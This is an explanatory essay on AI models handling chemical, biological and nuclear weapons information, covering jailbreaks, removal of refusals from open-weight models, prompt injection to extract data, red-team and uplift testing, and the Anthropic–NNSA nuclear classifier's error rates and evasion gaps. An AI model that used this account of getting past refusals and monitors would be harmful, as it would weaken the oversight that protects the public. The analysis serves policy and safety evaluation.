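# Whether AI systems can safely handle sensitive weapons information

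## What sensitive weapons information is and how an AI comes to handle it

Sensitive weapons information is technical knowledge that could help someone make, obtain or use a weapon. AI companies and governments now let AI models learn from it, read it, look for it in other people's conversations and sometimes generate it. In March 2026 Stephanie Hare, a technology researcher who co-presents the BBC programme *AI Decoded*, asked whether it is ever safe to use AI to handle sensitive information about chemicals, explosives, dirty bombs (ordinary explosives that scatter radioactive material) and other radiological weapons. Hare was responding to a job advertisement from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, for an expert in chemical weapons and explosives, according to Semafor's *Anthropic hires explosives expert to prevent misuse* (2026). In the BBC's article, which MyJoyOnline republished,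 Hare added that no treaty or other regulation covers this use of AI and that the work is happening "out of sight". The BBC also reported that some experts worry that the companies' approach gives AI tools weapons information, even if the tools are instructed not to use it.

"Sensitive information" and "handle" can each mean several things, and the risk depends on which is meant. A model that reads one secret document for a cleared engineer poses different risks from a chatbot that was trained on thousands of published chemistry papers and talks to anyone.

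### Three kinds of information

Classified information is information a government keeps secret because disclosing it could damage national security. Only people with a security clearance and a work-related need may see it. In the United States, the legal basis for classification is either a presidential order or the Atomic Energy Act. The Act has its own category for nuclear weapons information, called Restricted Data, which is secret from the moment it exists, no matter who produces it.

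The number of warheads in the US nuclear stockpile is a harmless example. The government kept the 2023 figure secret until July 2024, when it published a total of 3,748 as of September 2023. The Federation of American Scientists had estimated 3,708, only 40 fewer, according to its article *United States Discloses Nuclear Warhead Numbers; Restores Nuclear Transparency*. The Federation's *While Advocating Nuclear Transparency Abroad, Biden Administration Limits It At Home* describes how earlier policy on these figures had changed several times. The Department of Energy released the totals for 1945 to 1994, the Obama administration released the rest in 2010, the first Trump administration stopped the disclosures for three years, and the Biden administration refused later requests before it relented. Classification is therefore a government decision that the next government may reverse. It is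 also a poor guide to danger, since knowing how many warheads exist would not help anyone build one.

US law restricts some unclassified information. The National Archives' *Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI)* defines this kind as unclassified information that law, regulation or government-wide policy requires officials to safeguard. One example is the contents of a nuclear plant's security plan, which belong to a category that the National Archives' *CUI Category* page lists as Safeguards Information. Unauthorised disclosure of information in a related category, Unclassified Controlled Nuclear Information, carries civil and criminal penalties, according to the DoD CUI Program's *Unclassified Control Nuclear Information*. This category can include details of weapon components that the government once classified as Restricted Data, as the Department of Energy's *What Is UCNI?* explains.

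According to the National Archives glossary, the controls do not cover information that a private body holds in its own systems and that did not come from the government. An AI company that compiles a hazardous chemistry dataset from journals therefore holds nothing the controls cover, however dangerous the dataset is.

The remaining sensitive information is public but hazardous. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science with guidance from more than 100 experts, gives virology papers as an example. Anyone may read them, and vaccine researchers have to, but a model trained on them might be better at helping with harmful biology. Such knowledge is dual use, meaning useful for both legitimate and harmful purposes. It carries no official marking, and whether a given passage counts as harmful depends on who is asking and why. This is the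 kind of sensitive information that general-purpose chatbots are most likely to hold, because so much of their training text comes from the open internet. With a chatbot, a novice can find the relevant pieces and learn how they fit together faster than with a search engine.

### Five ways an AI model can handle it

A model can learn sensitive weapons information during training, which repeatedly adjusts its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its answers. What the model learns from a document is spread across those numbers, so nobody can delete the document from the model as they would delete a file. The model usually retains the substance of a document rather than its exact wording, but it sometimes stores a passage closely enough to reproduce it, which researchers call memorisation.

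Who can extract the information then depends on how the developer releases the model. Users of a hosted chatbot see only its answers. The developer trains the model to refuse dangerous requests, and determined users look for a jailbreak, an input that makes the model answer anyway. Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model. They don't need a jailbreak because they can remove the refusals with further training, and the developer cannot monitor what they do. Someone who stole a closed model's weights could do the same. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of stolen weights as of December 2025, but they cite research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers.

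Retrieval keeps the information outside the weights. A program searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to the user's question and places them in the model's context, the text it works from as it answers. The originals stay in the database, a copy passes through the context, and another copy may remain in the logs if the operator records prompts and answers. Once the operator has deleted all of these, the model no longer has the information. Until then, anyone whose questions the system will answer from that collection can obtain it, so security depends heavily on access control, the rules and technical barriers that determine who may use a model or see a document. Outsiders may also get in by hiding instructions in a web page or file that the model later reads, and Bengio and colleagues include the extraction of sensitive information among the possible results.

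Testers handle weapons information to find out what a model would give away. Some try to make the model fail, which is called red-teaming. Others measure uplift, which is how much more a person can do with the model than with other available sources. They usually compare people who have the model with people who have only the internet. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) describes one of the largest such studies, in which 527 people without expert knowledge wrote attack plans across all four CBRN areas (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) and 67 experts assessed the plans.

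The tasks, the plans and the experts' assessments in a study like that contain the hazardous material. The people running the study could disclose it, as could anyone who broke into their files. Some of it may also spread further. After this study, the developer added training examples aimed at the weaknesses it had found, so the findings affected the model's weights. Many researchers avoid the hazard by testing on harmless stand-ins, such as culturing low-risk bacteria. Weapons treaties and secrecy laws also encourage this, and some researchers withhold their results altogether.

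Companies also use AI to screen conversations. A classifier is a separate model that sorts them, for example into harmful and harmless, so that the operator can block or review some of them. Anthropic's *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership* describes a classifier for nuclear topics, which the company built with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the US agency in charge of the warhead stockpile, and already runs on Claude conversations. To recognise a dangerous question, a classifier needs some information about what makes it dangerous. That information can be in the classifier's weights, if the developer trains it on examples, or in the prompt, if the developer gives a general language model written instructions for sorting. *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body of the leading AI companies, covers both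 designs. Ordinary users see no text from the classifier, only the effect of its decision. The operator's staff can see the examples, the instructions and the flagged conversations, some of which may contain weapons information that a user supplied.

A model may also produce weapons information that nobody gave it. The Frontier Model Forum warns that dangerous abilities can emerge from a mix of harmless training data, such as general chemistry combined with unrelated optimisation techniques. Human analysts do something similar when they estimate a secret warhead total to within 40. Biological models, which train on biological data instead of ordinary text, can go beyond the published literature. Researchers have used one to generate a significantly modified virus from scratch, though it infects bacteria, not people.

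In these cases the information is not stored anywhere until the model produces it. After that, the output and any logs contain it, and the person who asked has it. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) points out that the biological models have no representation of a user's intent and cannot decline a request. Preventing misuse of these models therefore has to depend mostly on controlling who may use them.

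### The case for inherent risk, and the replies

Critics think that handling weapons information is inherently risky, whatever instructions the model has. If their four premises hold, any model that handles such information may disclose it, nobody can repair the damage afterwards, and nobody outside the company or agency can find out how likely disclosure is. Defenders point to the physical difficulty of making a weapon and to safeguards, which GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* sorts into five practices: filtering training data, further training, monitoring, access control and evaluation before release.

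1. Information given to a model can come out again. Developers train models, and supply them with documents, precisely so that the contents will shape the answers. A path from the information to the output is therefore part of the design, and an attacker has only to find a use of it that the developer did not intend. Defenders reply that the dangerous part can be absent, since a model cannot generate what its initial training lacked unless later training or a supplied document adds it, as *Position* (2026), a paper on the techniques for controlling language models, observes.

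2. Instructions not to reveal it are unreliable. A refusal is a learned tendency, and unusual wording can defeat it. Bengio (2025), in *Second Key Update*, reported that sophisticated attackers got past safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts. One crowd-sourcing project collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models. Defenders reply that nobody has to trust the model's own restraint, because separate classifiers can block a dangerous request or answer even where refusal fails.

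3. A leak cannot be undone. Someone who has read an answer keeps it. The developer of an open-weight model cannot recall the copies either: hosting sites can take the files down, which stops casual users, but people who have already downloaded them can go on sharing them. Defenders reply that access control can confine a model to cleared users, so that whatever comes out reaches only people already entitled to see it.

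4. Outsiders cannot check. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Second key update* (2025), a summary of the same review by Bengio, notes that companies' safety commitments are difficult to verify from outside. Governments classify much of the relevant data, and developers publish their weapons tests in varying detail or not at all. Defenders reply that safety does not rest on the companies' word alone, because information is of little use to a novice without equipment, regulated materials and the skill to carry out complex procedures.

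Not every reply is available in every case. An engineer who asks a model about a secret document needs the model to have access to it, so the information can't be kept out. A public chatbot has no group of cleared users, and a classifier on a company's servers can't screen the use of a model running on a stranger's own computer. The reply about materials and skill applies everywhere, but its strength depends on how much of the missing skill a model can supply. Bengio and colleagues had mixed evidence on this in early 2026. Earlier uplift studies, many of them small, had found little or no effect. A later one found that models without safeguards gave substantial help on proxy tasks for acquiring a biological weapon, and in a separate test OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols.

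## Hiring weapons experts to make chatbots safer

The advertisement that prompted Hare's question was for a policy manager in chemical weapons and high-yield explosives. A copy from April, Anthropic's *Policy Manager, Chemical Weapons and High Yield Explosives* (2026), describes a suitable candidate as having a doctorate in chemistry or a related field, at least five years' experience in chemical weapons or explosives defence, and knowledge of dirty bombs. The salary was $245,000 to $285,000. Anthropic had posted the job by 13 January 2026, two months before the press reported on it. Capacity's *Anthropic scrambles to avoid ‘catastrophic AI misuse’ with weapons expert hire* (2026) reported in March that OpenAI had a similar vacancy for a researcher in biological and chemical risks.

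By July, Anthropic had 32 openings for people to prevent misuse of its models, according to Axios' *Help wanted*. Not all of them were for weapons experts, since the roles Axios named included analysts of financial scams and cybercrime. Anthropic was still hiring for weapons work in August, the date of its listing *Policy Design Manager, Conventional Weapons* (2026).

Both companies described the jobs as protective. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that the company hires experts in sensitive fields to stress-test its systems and strengthen its defences before releasing a model. OpenAI's listing, *Researcher, Frontier Biological and Chemical Risks*, is for a job on a team that measures dangerous capabilities and tries to improve safeguards as those capabilities grow.

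The experts in the BBC's article feared that the work would give AI tools weapons information. Whether it does depends on what the job involves. Semafor reported that the new employee would help train Claude, which those experts have most reason to fear, but the advertisement does not list training among the duties. It lists tests, threat models, detection systems, guardrails and the review of users' conversations, each of which uses weapons knowledge differently.

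### Where an expert's knowledge goes

The work starts with a threat model, an account of how an attacker might get from an idea to a usable weapon. According to Anthropic's advertisement, it should cover starting materials, production routes and methods of weaponisation. A threat model may be the most hazardous document in the process because it puts the steps in order. The expert's colleagues need to read it, but it can stay in a restricted file because the chatbot doesn't need it.

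The expert uses the threat model to write rules on what the chatbot may discuss. OpenAI advertised a senior post for someone to write such rules, along with taxonomies (sorted lists of topics), to guide its models' answers on chemistry and biology. A developer can put the rules in the instructions given to a model before each conversation, or train the model to follow them, which changes its weights. A broad rule against helping with nerve agents reveals nothing sensitive, but a narrow rule is better for legitimate chemists because it blocks less. The narrow rule has to identify the step it forbids, so it contains more of what the expert knows.

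The expert also writes test questions. Putting one to a model adds the question to the model's context and the answer to the logs, but doesn't change the weights. A leak is more likely to come from people. OpenAI's *Biosafety Red Teaming Specialist* describes a bounty programme that pays outside researchers for successful attacks on its biological safeguards. The specialist vets the applicants, updates the challenge questions and reviews the submissions, so some of the sensitive material reaches people outside OpenAI.

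The expert marks the answers using a rubric they write, which lists what a correct answer must contain. For a dangerous question, the rubric is in effect an answer key. OpenAI's researcher is expected to define both the rubrics and the graders, which are the programs that apply them. If the grader is another language model, the answer key also enters that model's context, but it still does not reach the chatbot's weights.

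That changes when the developer acts on the results. Anthropic's *Safeguards Enforcement Analyst, Safety Evaluations* describes an analyst who helps turn test findings into better model behaviour. Developers often do this through further training, as the developer did after the study of 527 novices. The simplest training example pairs a dangerous request with a refusal, which teaches the model which questions are dangerous but not how to answer them. Some training methods, however, show the model a bad answer next to a good one so that it learns to prefer the good one. A developer who used real dangerous answers for this would put weapons information into the training data.

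Classifiers need more detail, and if the developer trains one on examples of harmless and harmful chemistry, the expert's knowledge ends up in its weights. Users cannot make the classifier output that knowledge, although someone who tried many variations could learn roughly what it blocks. Theft is a greater worry if the developer built the classifier from a general language model, because the thief might be able to make it generate text again. The raw material can be very sensitive. Anthropic's *Research Engineer/Scientist, CBRN (Rad/Nuke)* describes a role that includes building classifiers and nuclear threat datasets and can involve highly classified data.

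The last stage is the review of flagged conversations. Anthropic's *Safeguards Enforcement Analyst, Chem & Explosives Harms* (2026) describes an employee who reads real exchanges and decides whether each is benign research or a credible attempt at harm. The analyst also works with engineers to improve the detection models, so dangerous conversations can help the company detect later ones. McPhillips (2026), in *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*, reported that Anthropic announced in September 2026 that it had blocked several accounts whose use of its models could have supported the development of biological weapons. Making that kind of judgement requires knowing what such development involves.

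### Keeping the hazardous material apart

Defenders can therefore reply that the critics are wrong about where the experts' knowledge goes. The threat models and answer keys belong in restricted files and the detailed examples in a filter, while the chatbot needs to learn only what to refuse.

Defenders of hiring weapons experts can add that chatbots already have a good deal of weapons-related knowledge. Anthropic judged that its Claude Mythos 5.1 model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. Models acquire most of their scientific knowledge from general training text, long before a policy manager writes any rules, so firing the experts would leave that knowledge in place and make it harder to detect.

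But an expert's files are valuable because they go beyond what the model knows. *Section 2*, an outside summary of Anthropic's tests of an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, reports that two specialists in chemical weapons defence found the model a useful aid but incapable of novel insights. To judge this, they had to compare the model's answers with their own better ones. If written down, those comparisons would be more useful to an attacker than the model was. Whether the defenders' reply succeeds depends on how testers build and guard such material.

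*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) presents a benchmark, or standard test for comparing models, that avoids much of the hazard by leaving out the most dangerous knowledge. The initials stand for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. The test has 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, and cost more than $200,000 to develop. The questions cover material close to the dangerous knowledge, such as an earlier stage of the same research, a neighbouring topic or a single component of an attack.

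Experts then flagged questions as too sensitive to publish, and the researchers removed every flagged question. Two more experts checked each remaining biology and chemistry question, and outside lawyers helped assess the whole set against US export controls. The team kept 122 of the rejected biology questions as a private test.

Li and colleagues used the private questions to check whether the public ones were a good substitute. If they were, a model's scores on the two sets should be close. They tested two open-weight models before and after using a technique meant to remove hazardous knowledge. Yi-34B fell from 76% to 31% on the public biology questions, where guessing would score 25%, and its private score fell with it. The other model showed the same pattern. A harmless-looking test can therefore track more dangerous knowledge, at least for multiple-choice questions and models of that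 period.

The benchmark is still in use. Amazon ran 1,273 of its biology questions and 408 of its chemistry questions on a new model, according to *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2026). But the benchmark's limits matter more now than they did in 2024. Li and colleagues warned that a high score does not prove that a model is dangerous, because the model may be unable to combine the facts into a working sequence. Leading models now have enough knowledge that developers most need to measure this ability, which takes realistic tasks and people who can judge them. MCNAIR, in an outside review of the public evidence on Claude Mythos 5.1, found that Anthropic's judgement about novel weapons rested mostly on red-teaming by experts and non-experts. Proxy questions can reduce how much hazardous material testers need, but testers still need some.

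Testers disagree about how much of their test material to publish. *SciHazard* (2026) publishes its full set of 2,400 harmful questions and 600 harmless ones so that others can repeat and audit the work. Its developers started from official control lists and documented attacks, and experts confirmed the main technical obstacles for each hazard. Even when the sources are public, sorting scattered facts by the obstacles an attacker would face helps the attacker. *BioDisclose* (2026), a biomedical benchmark from the same month, is more cautious. It retains sanitised content, labels and other non-sensitive data, which is enough for others to check the statistics without seeing unnecessary operational detail.

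Developers may also accidentally train a chatbot on a public test set, because they collect training text from the internet. Testers therefore insert a canary string, a distinctive piece of text that lets developers find the file and leave it out. The string doesn't stop a developer who fails to look for it, or an attacker who deliberately trains an open-weight model on the questions.

SecureBio, an organisation that tests models for biological risk before their release, has stricter rules. It keeps some tasks to itself and compares a model's scores on them with its scores on the rest. A gap would suggest that the rest had leaked. When it runs its private tests, it withholds the solutions from AI companies. It reports only overall results, forbids companies to train on any part of its tests, and looks for tasks that have become public. SecureBio says its procedures would prevent harmful misuse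 even if a company broke the contract. If it follows these rules, companies never see the answer keys to its private tests, so they cannot train models on those answers.

The companies' own test sets differ because the same organisation holds the hazardous files and can train models on them. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, sorted information from biological safety tests into three tiers in its March 2025 *Issue Brief*. It recommended publishing general methods and main findings, sharing full threat models only within trusted networks, and confining private datasets to developers, evaluators and national security bodies that need them. These recommendations cover disclosure, but not who inside a company may open a file or whether a training team may use it.

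The Forum's most restricted tier also includes training data that makes a model better at a biological test. Testers sometimes strengthen a model this way to learn what a determined attacker could get from it. SecureBio asks for versions without safety filters or safety training. The public never uses these versions, so the defenders' reply still holds for the deployed chatbot. But a company may have a more dangerous model on its servers because of its safety work, and securing that model's weights then matters as much as securing the files.

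Separation is therefore a sound design, and SecureBio's practice shows that it is feasible. Outsiders have much less evidence of how well companies maintain it. Anthropic's and OpenAI's job advertisements don't describe how staff store threat models or answer keys. The only related detail is a requirement, in the advertisement for the nuclear post, to handle classified material appropriately.

Hare's complaint about work "out of sight" is therefore partly justified. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were among the most detailed available. All three were weak on examples of test material. Some secrecy is unavoidable, because publishing the questions would spread the hazard. But the Forum itself had recommended that reports include one example question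 with the dangerous details removed, so the companies could have safely shown more.

### What treaties and laws cover

Several treaties and laws apply to parts of this use of AI, so Hare's claim that no treaty or other regulation covers it is too broad. But none of the main ones specifies how a company should protect an expert's threat model or answer key.

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons. It also forbids member states to help anyone do these things "in any way", and requires them to apply the bans to people and companies through criminal law. Its declarations and inspections cover chemicals and the plants that handle them, and there is no procedure for inspecting a chatbot or a set of test questions. The Convention allows work on protection against chemical weapons, and AI companies describe their work this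 way. The US law that implements the Convention punishes people who *knowingly* assist, so a developer whose chatbot disclosed weapons information by accident would probably not be guilty.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 similarly bans biological agents and toxins in types and quantities that have no peaceful justification, and it has no inspectorate. Neither convention covers dirty bombs, which Hare mentioned. A 2005 convention on nuclear terrorism requires states to criminalise making or possessing radioactive devices with intent to cause serious harm, but it too covers materials, devices and acts.

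A 1999 US statute makes it a crime to teach or distribute instructions for explosives or weapons of mass destruction if the person intends them to be used for a violent federal crime, or knows that the recipient intends to use them for one. Safety testers usually have neither the intent nor the knowledge, so the statute does not normally apply to their work.

Export controls come closest to regulating the experts' files. US rules restrict the transfer of certain technical data as well as goods, and showing the data to a foreign national inside the United States can count as an export. OpenAI's research post is open only to US citizens, permanent residents, refugees and people granted asylum because the work may involve controlled data. Anthropic's advertisement for the chemical weapons post has no such restriction, and the company offers to sponsor visas. The companies may expect to handle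 different material, or they may comply with the same rules in different ways.

These controls can apply to a private company's dataset, although the rules on Controlled Unclassified Information do not. But they generally exempt published information, which includes most of the hazardous public knowledge that chatbots learn. They restrict who can receive controlled data, but let a company decide whether to train a model on it, as long as no unauthorised person gets access. Nuclear technology has its own export rules.

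The EU AI Act, a general AI law, requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, including by simulated attack, reduce serious risks, and secure both the models and their physical infrastructure. Signatories to the voluntary code of practice that accompanies the Act must assess risks that include CBRN weapons. The Act's duties for these developers began to apply in August 2025, seven months before Hare spoke, though the European Commission could not enforce them until August 2026. The Act does not apply to models used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

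California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model gives expert-level help with a CBRN weapon. The law excludes harm from information from a model if the public could find that information elsewhere in substantially similar form. It also lets companies remove details from their published documents to protect public safety or national security, so outsiders may see a company's general method without the tests behind it. New York's similar RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027.

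The European and Californian laws thus make the work that worried Hare hard to avoid. A developer can hardly assess whether its model would help with a chemical weapon without someone who knows how chemical weapons are made, and that person has to write something down. Yet the laws' security provisions deal far more with the model than with this written material. There is also no official definition of what counts as dangerous. The biosecurity researcher Jassi Pannu pointed out in Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) that no expert-backed guidance exists on which biological data pose meaningful risks, so developers have to guess what to exclude from training.

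California requires developers to report critical safety incidents, which include harm from a catastrophic risk, a loss of control that hurts someone, certain kinds of deception by a model, and the theft of model weights if the theft leads to death or injury. The theft of a file of weapons questions and expert answers would not qualify until someone used the file to cause a catastrophe.

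## The nuclear-weapons filter built by Anthropic and the US government

Much of what a nuclear warhead designer knows is Restricted Data, which only people with US government clearances may see. Anthropic can hire a chemist to write threat models and answer keys, but it cannot easily tell whether a chatbot's answer about nuclear weapons is wrong, harmless or close to a secret. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which looks after the US warhead stockpile, can tell, but it is not allowed to explain its judgments to people without clearances. Anthropic and NNSA began working on this problem in 2024, and in August 2025 Anthropic announced the resulting classifier, which checks conversations with Claude for signs of nuclear weapons development.

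### Keeping the secrets on the government's side

Testing began before the filter was built. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* reported in November 2024 that NNSA had been red-teaming Claude 3 Sonnet since April. The pilot was due to run until February 2025, and NNSA then tested the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The testers used a cloud approved for Top Secret information, the highest of the three main US classification levels. Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) in such an environment.

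The setting matters because questions can reveal secrets as easily as answers can. A warhead specialist's detailed questions to the public chatbot would end up in a company's logs. In the government's cloud, the questions and answers stay with NNSA. Nothing the testers typed could reach the public version of Claude unless someone later trained it on the transcripts.

In October 2024 President Biden signed a national security memorandum on AI, *Memorandum on Advancing the United States*. It put NNSA in charge of testing frontier models for nuclear and radiological risk for the whole government, according to the Department of Energy's *DOE and NNSA Advance Historic Effort to Harness AI National Security Mission* (2024). The memorandum also called for facilities that could run both classified and unclassified tests, including tests that use Restricted Data. Testers at such facilities can compare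 a model's answer with the classified information itself. The findings on Claude are secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether anyone made that comparison.

In its February 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic wrote that NNSA shares only high-level metrics and guidance with the company, and that the company does not publish the results. But after a year of testing, NNSA also gave Anthropic a list of risk indicators, which are topics and technical details that suggest someone is working on a weapon rather than on energy, medicine or policy. Marina Favaro, who leads Anthropic's national security policy, told Gault (2025), in *Anthropic Has a Plan to Keep Its AI From Building a Nuclear Weapon*, that the list is controlled but not classified. Anthropic's engineers and other companies could therefore work with it.

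This arrangement limits the filter, because NNSA could put on the list only what it was willing to release. If a topic's importance is secret, the topic cannot appear on the list, and the filter may miss questions about it. The list also reveals what NNSA regards as warning signs, which is a good reason to control it. The separation may also be incomplete, since Anthropic's nuclear position can involve highly classified data.

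### The test

To test the classifier, Anthropic needed realistic conversations with known labels. NNSA could not supply classified examples, and Anthropic had to protect its users' data, so the company generated synthetic prompts from examples NNSA provided, more than 300 according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. Anthropic ran these through the classifier and sent the results to NNSA, which checked that the scores matched the intended labels. Anthropic then adjusted the classifier and repeated the process.

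Anthropic reported that the classifier labelled 96.2% of the prompts correctly. It recognised 94.8% of the prompts about nuclear weapons, missed the other 5.2%, and raised no false alarms. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* at first mistakenly described the 5.2% as harmless conversations that the classifier had labelled harmful, but Axios later corrected the story.

The share of harmless prompts follows from these percentages. If *p* is the share of concerning prompts, overall accuracy is 0.948*p* + (1 − *p*), because the classifier got every harmless prompt right. Setting this equal to 0.962 gives a *p* of about 0.73, so a set of 300 would contain about 220 concerning prompts and 80 harmless ones.

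"No false alarms" therefore means none in about 80 attempts, which is weak evidence about a filter that has to screen enormous numbers of harmless conversations. A classifier that wrongly flagged 3.6% of harmless conversations would still have a 5% chance of making no mistakes in 80, so the test cannot confidently rule out a false-alarm rate that high. The miss rate is also uncertain, since about 11 misses in 220 are compatible with a true rate between 3% and 9%.

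Both ranges assume that real conversations resemble the test prompts. Anthropic used the same agency's guidance to write the prompts and build the classifier, so the two probably share assumptions about what a dangerous question looks like. Someone who wants to hide their purpose will word their questions differently. Repeated adjustment can also inflate the score if the developers test the classifier on prompts they have already used to correct it. Anthropic rightly called the testing preliminary.

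### One million conversations

Even an accurate filter can produce mostly false alarms if what it detects is rare. Suppose 100 out of one million chatbot conversations about nuclear topics are concerning. Nobody outside the companies knows the real proportion, but students, engineers, patients and newspaper readers must far outnumber people who want a bomb.

A reader may take "96% accuracy" to mean a 4% error rate in both directions. At that rate, the filter would catch 96 of the 100 concerning conversations. It would also wrongly flag about 40,000 of the 999,900 harmless ones, so only one flagged conversation in 418 would be concerning.

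With the published split, the filter catches about 95 conversations, misses five and raises no false alarms. But if the true false-alarm rate is 3.6%, the highest rate reasonably consistent with the test, it wrongly flags about 36,000 conversations, almost as many as before.

| Assumed errors | Concerning conversations caught | Missed | Harmless conversations flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
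| 4% in both directions | 96 | 4 | about 40,000 | 1 in 418 |
| 5.2% missed, no false alarms | about 95 | about 5 | 0 | all |
| 5.2% missed, 3.6% false alarms | about 95 | about 5 | about 36,000 | about 1 in 380 |

The published test is therefore consistent with both a nearly perfect filter and one whose alarms are almost all false. At least half the flags would be correct only if the filter wrongly flagged no more than about one in 10,000 harmless conversations. Demonstrating a rate that low would take about 30,000 harmless test prompts with no false alarms, several hundred times as many as Anthropic appears to have used.

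Human review can remove most of the false alarms, but it is slow. If a reviewer needs five minutes for each conversation, the 40,000 flags in the first row would take over 3,300 hours, nearly two years of full-time work. The reviewer would see a concerning conversation about once a week, and people who almost never find what they are looking for tend to stop noticing it. Reviewers also make mistakes. If they wrongly confirmed 1% of the false alarms, 400 innocent users would remain under suspicion, four times the number of genuine cases. The company's staff would also have to read tens of thousands of private conversations.

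An automatic second step can reduce the number of conversations people have to read. If it cleared 99% of the false alarms and kept every genuine case, about 500 conversations would remain, which is a manageable amount for a week, and one in five would be concerning. In practice, it would also wrongly clear some dangerous conversations.

Reviewers cannot recover the four or five conversations that the filter missed, because they never see them. Someone seriously trying to build a weapon would probably come back, which gives the filter more chances. If its misses were independent, the chance of missing three conversations in a row would be about one in 7,000. But they are unlikely to be independent, because a person whose way of asking gets past the filter once will probably get past it again.

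### What happened on real conversations

Anthropic took the absence of false alarms to suggest that the classifier would not flag legitimate discussions. In real use, however, it soon flagged conversations about nuclear weapons that only concerned news from the Middle East. A second step, which Anthropic calls hierarchical summarisation, looks at several flagged conversations together, and with that extra context it correctly identified these as discussions of current affairs.

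The episode supports Anthropic's conclusion that tools work better together. It also shows that the filter's false-alarm rate depends on the questions people ask. A war or a film about the atomic bomb can change what millions of people ask about within days, and a set of prompts written in advance will not contain the new questions.

As evidence that the filter catches what it should, Anthropic reported that it flagged deliberately concerning prompts from some of the company's own red-teamers, who did not know it was running. This is better evidence than a staged demonstration because the testers did not write their prompts with the filter in mind, but they were not trying to evade it either. Anthropic gave no example of the filter catching an outsider with bad intentions and no counts of right and wrong flags, so nobody else can add a real false-alarm rate to the table above.

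At the time of the announcement, the classifier was an experimental addition that monitored only a percentage of Claude's traffic. Even a perfectly accurate filter that checks a tenth of all conversations can catch only about a tenth of the concerning ones. The announcement also presented the classifier as a way to monitor for misuse, and a monitoring tool that leads to a later review does not stop the answer from reaching the user. To prevent that, Claude still depends on its refusals and on any filter that blocks in real time, as some of Anthropic's filters for biological questions do.

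### Whether other companies use it

Anthropic wanted other AI developers to adopt the filter. It promised to share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum, and a spokesperson told FedScoop that other companies could easily implement the tool. Those companies would still need the controlled list, or enough guidance from NNSA to write their own.

No other developer appears to have announced that it uses the filter. The Frontier Model Forum's *Research Update* (January 2026) mentions classifiers as a possible safeguard and links to Anthropic's work, but names no company that has adopted the filter. The only news item on the Forum's *AI-Nuclear Workstream* page covers Anthropic's original announcement. Companies may have adopted the filter quietly, since the Forum publishes material on nuclear threats only after experts have reviewed it. Some may have built their own filters.

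In February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company refused to let the military use Claude without restrictions. By then the Energy Department, which includes NNSA, was using Claude as well as testing it. Claude was available across Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a nuclear weapons laboratory with nearly 10,000 employees, according to Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026). *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (Salem, 2026) quotes an NNSA spokesperson as saying that the department was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and all its uses of the company's technology, in a statement that did not mention the classifier.

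The dispute continued into September, when Croxton (2026), in *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*, reported that the company had failed to overturn a Pentagon label more often applied to firms with suspected ties to hostile governments. Anthropic can keep running its existing classifier without NNSA's help. Testing new models is harder because, as the company wrote in February, it runs no nuclear or radiological evaluations of its own. The contents list of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, has sections on chemical and biological tests but none on nuclear ones. This does not prove NNSA has stopped testing, since its results were never public. But if it has stopped, Anthropic may be releasing more capable models without an expert check on what nuclear-weapons information they can produce.

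### Khlaaf's objections

Heidy Khlaaf, who has a background in nuclear safety, is the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation often critical of AI companies. The institute reports that she considers Anthropic's promise both a magic trick and "security theater". She argues that a language model is only as good as its training data. If Claude never learned nuclear secrets, NNSA's testers could not have extracted any, and their failure to do so would be weak evidence of how thorough they were. She told Gault that a filter built on that result would be inadequate.

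She is right about the inference, because a test that finds nothing may mean that the safeguards work, that the model lacks the knowledge, or that the testers asked the wrong questions. NNSA's results are also secret, so outsiders cannot be certain that it found nothing, and they cannot use the tests as evidence for either position.

The filter can still be useful when Claude has no sensitive weapons information to give, because it checks users' messages as well as Claude's answers. It can alert Anthropic to an attempt to get such information, even though there is no leak to prevent. It could also detect a user who supplies sensitive details and asks for help with them. Gaps in what Claude learned in training would not limit the danger in that case, because the user would be providing the missing information.

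Khlaaf also objected that the project assumes nuclear abilities will emerge in models without special training, which she said the science does not support. Anthropic replied that it builds safety systems in advance to deal with future risks. This is a reasonable answer about timing, since a filter started only after a dangerous model exists would come too late, but it includes no evidence that the danger is coming. Published research offers little support for either side. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025), published in *Risk Analysis* that December, noted that academics had done relatively little systematic work on whether language models could help nuclear weapons spread. Khlaaf was also speaking in October 2025, about models that Anthropic has since replaced with much more capable ones.

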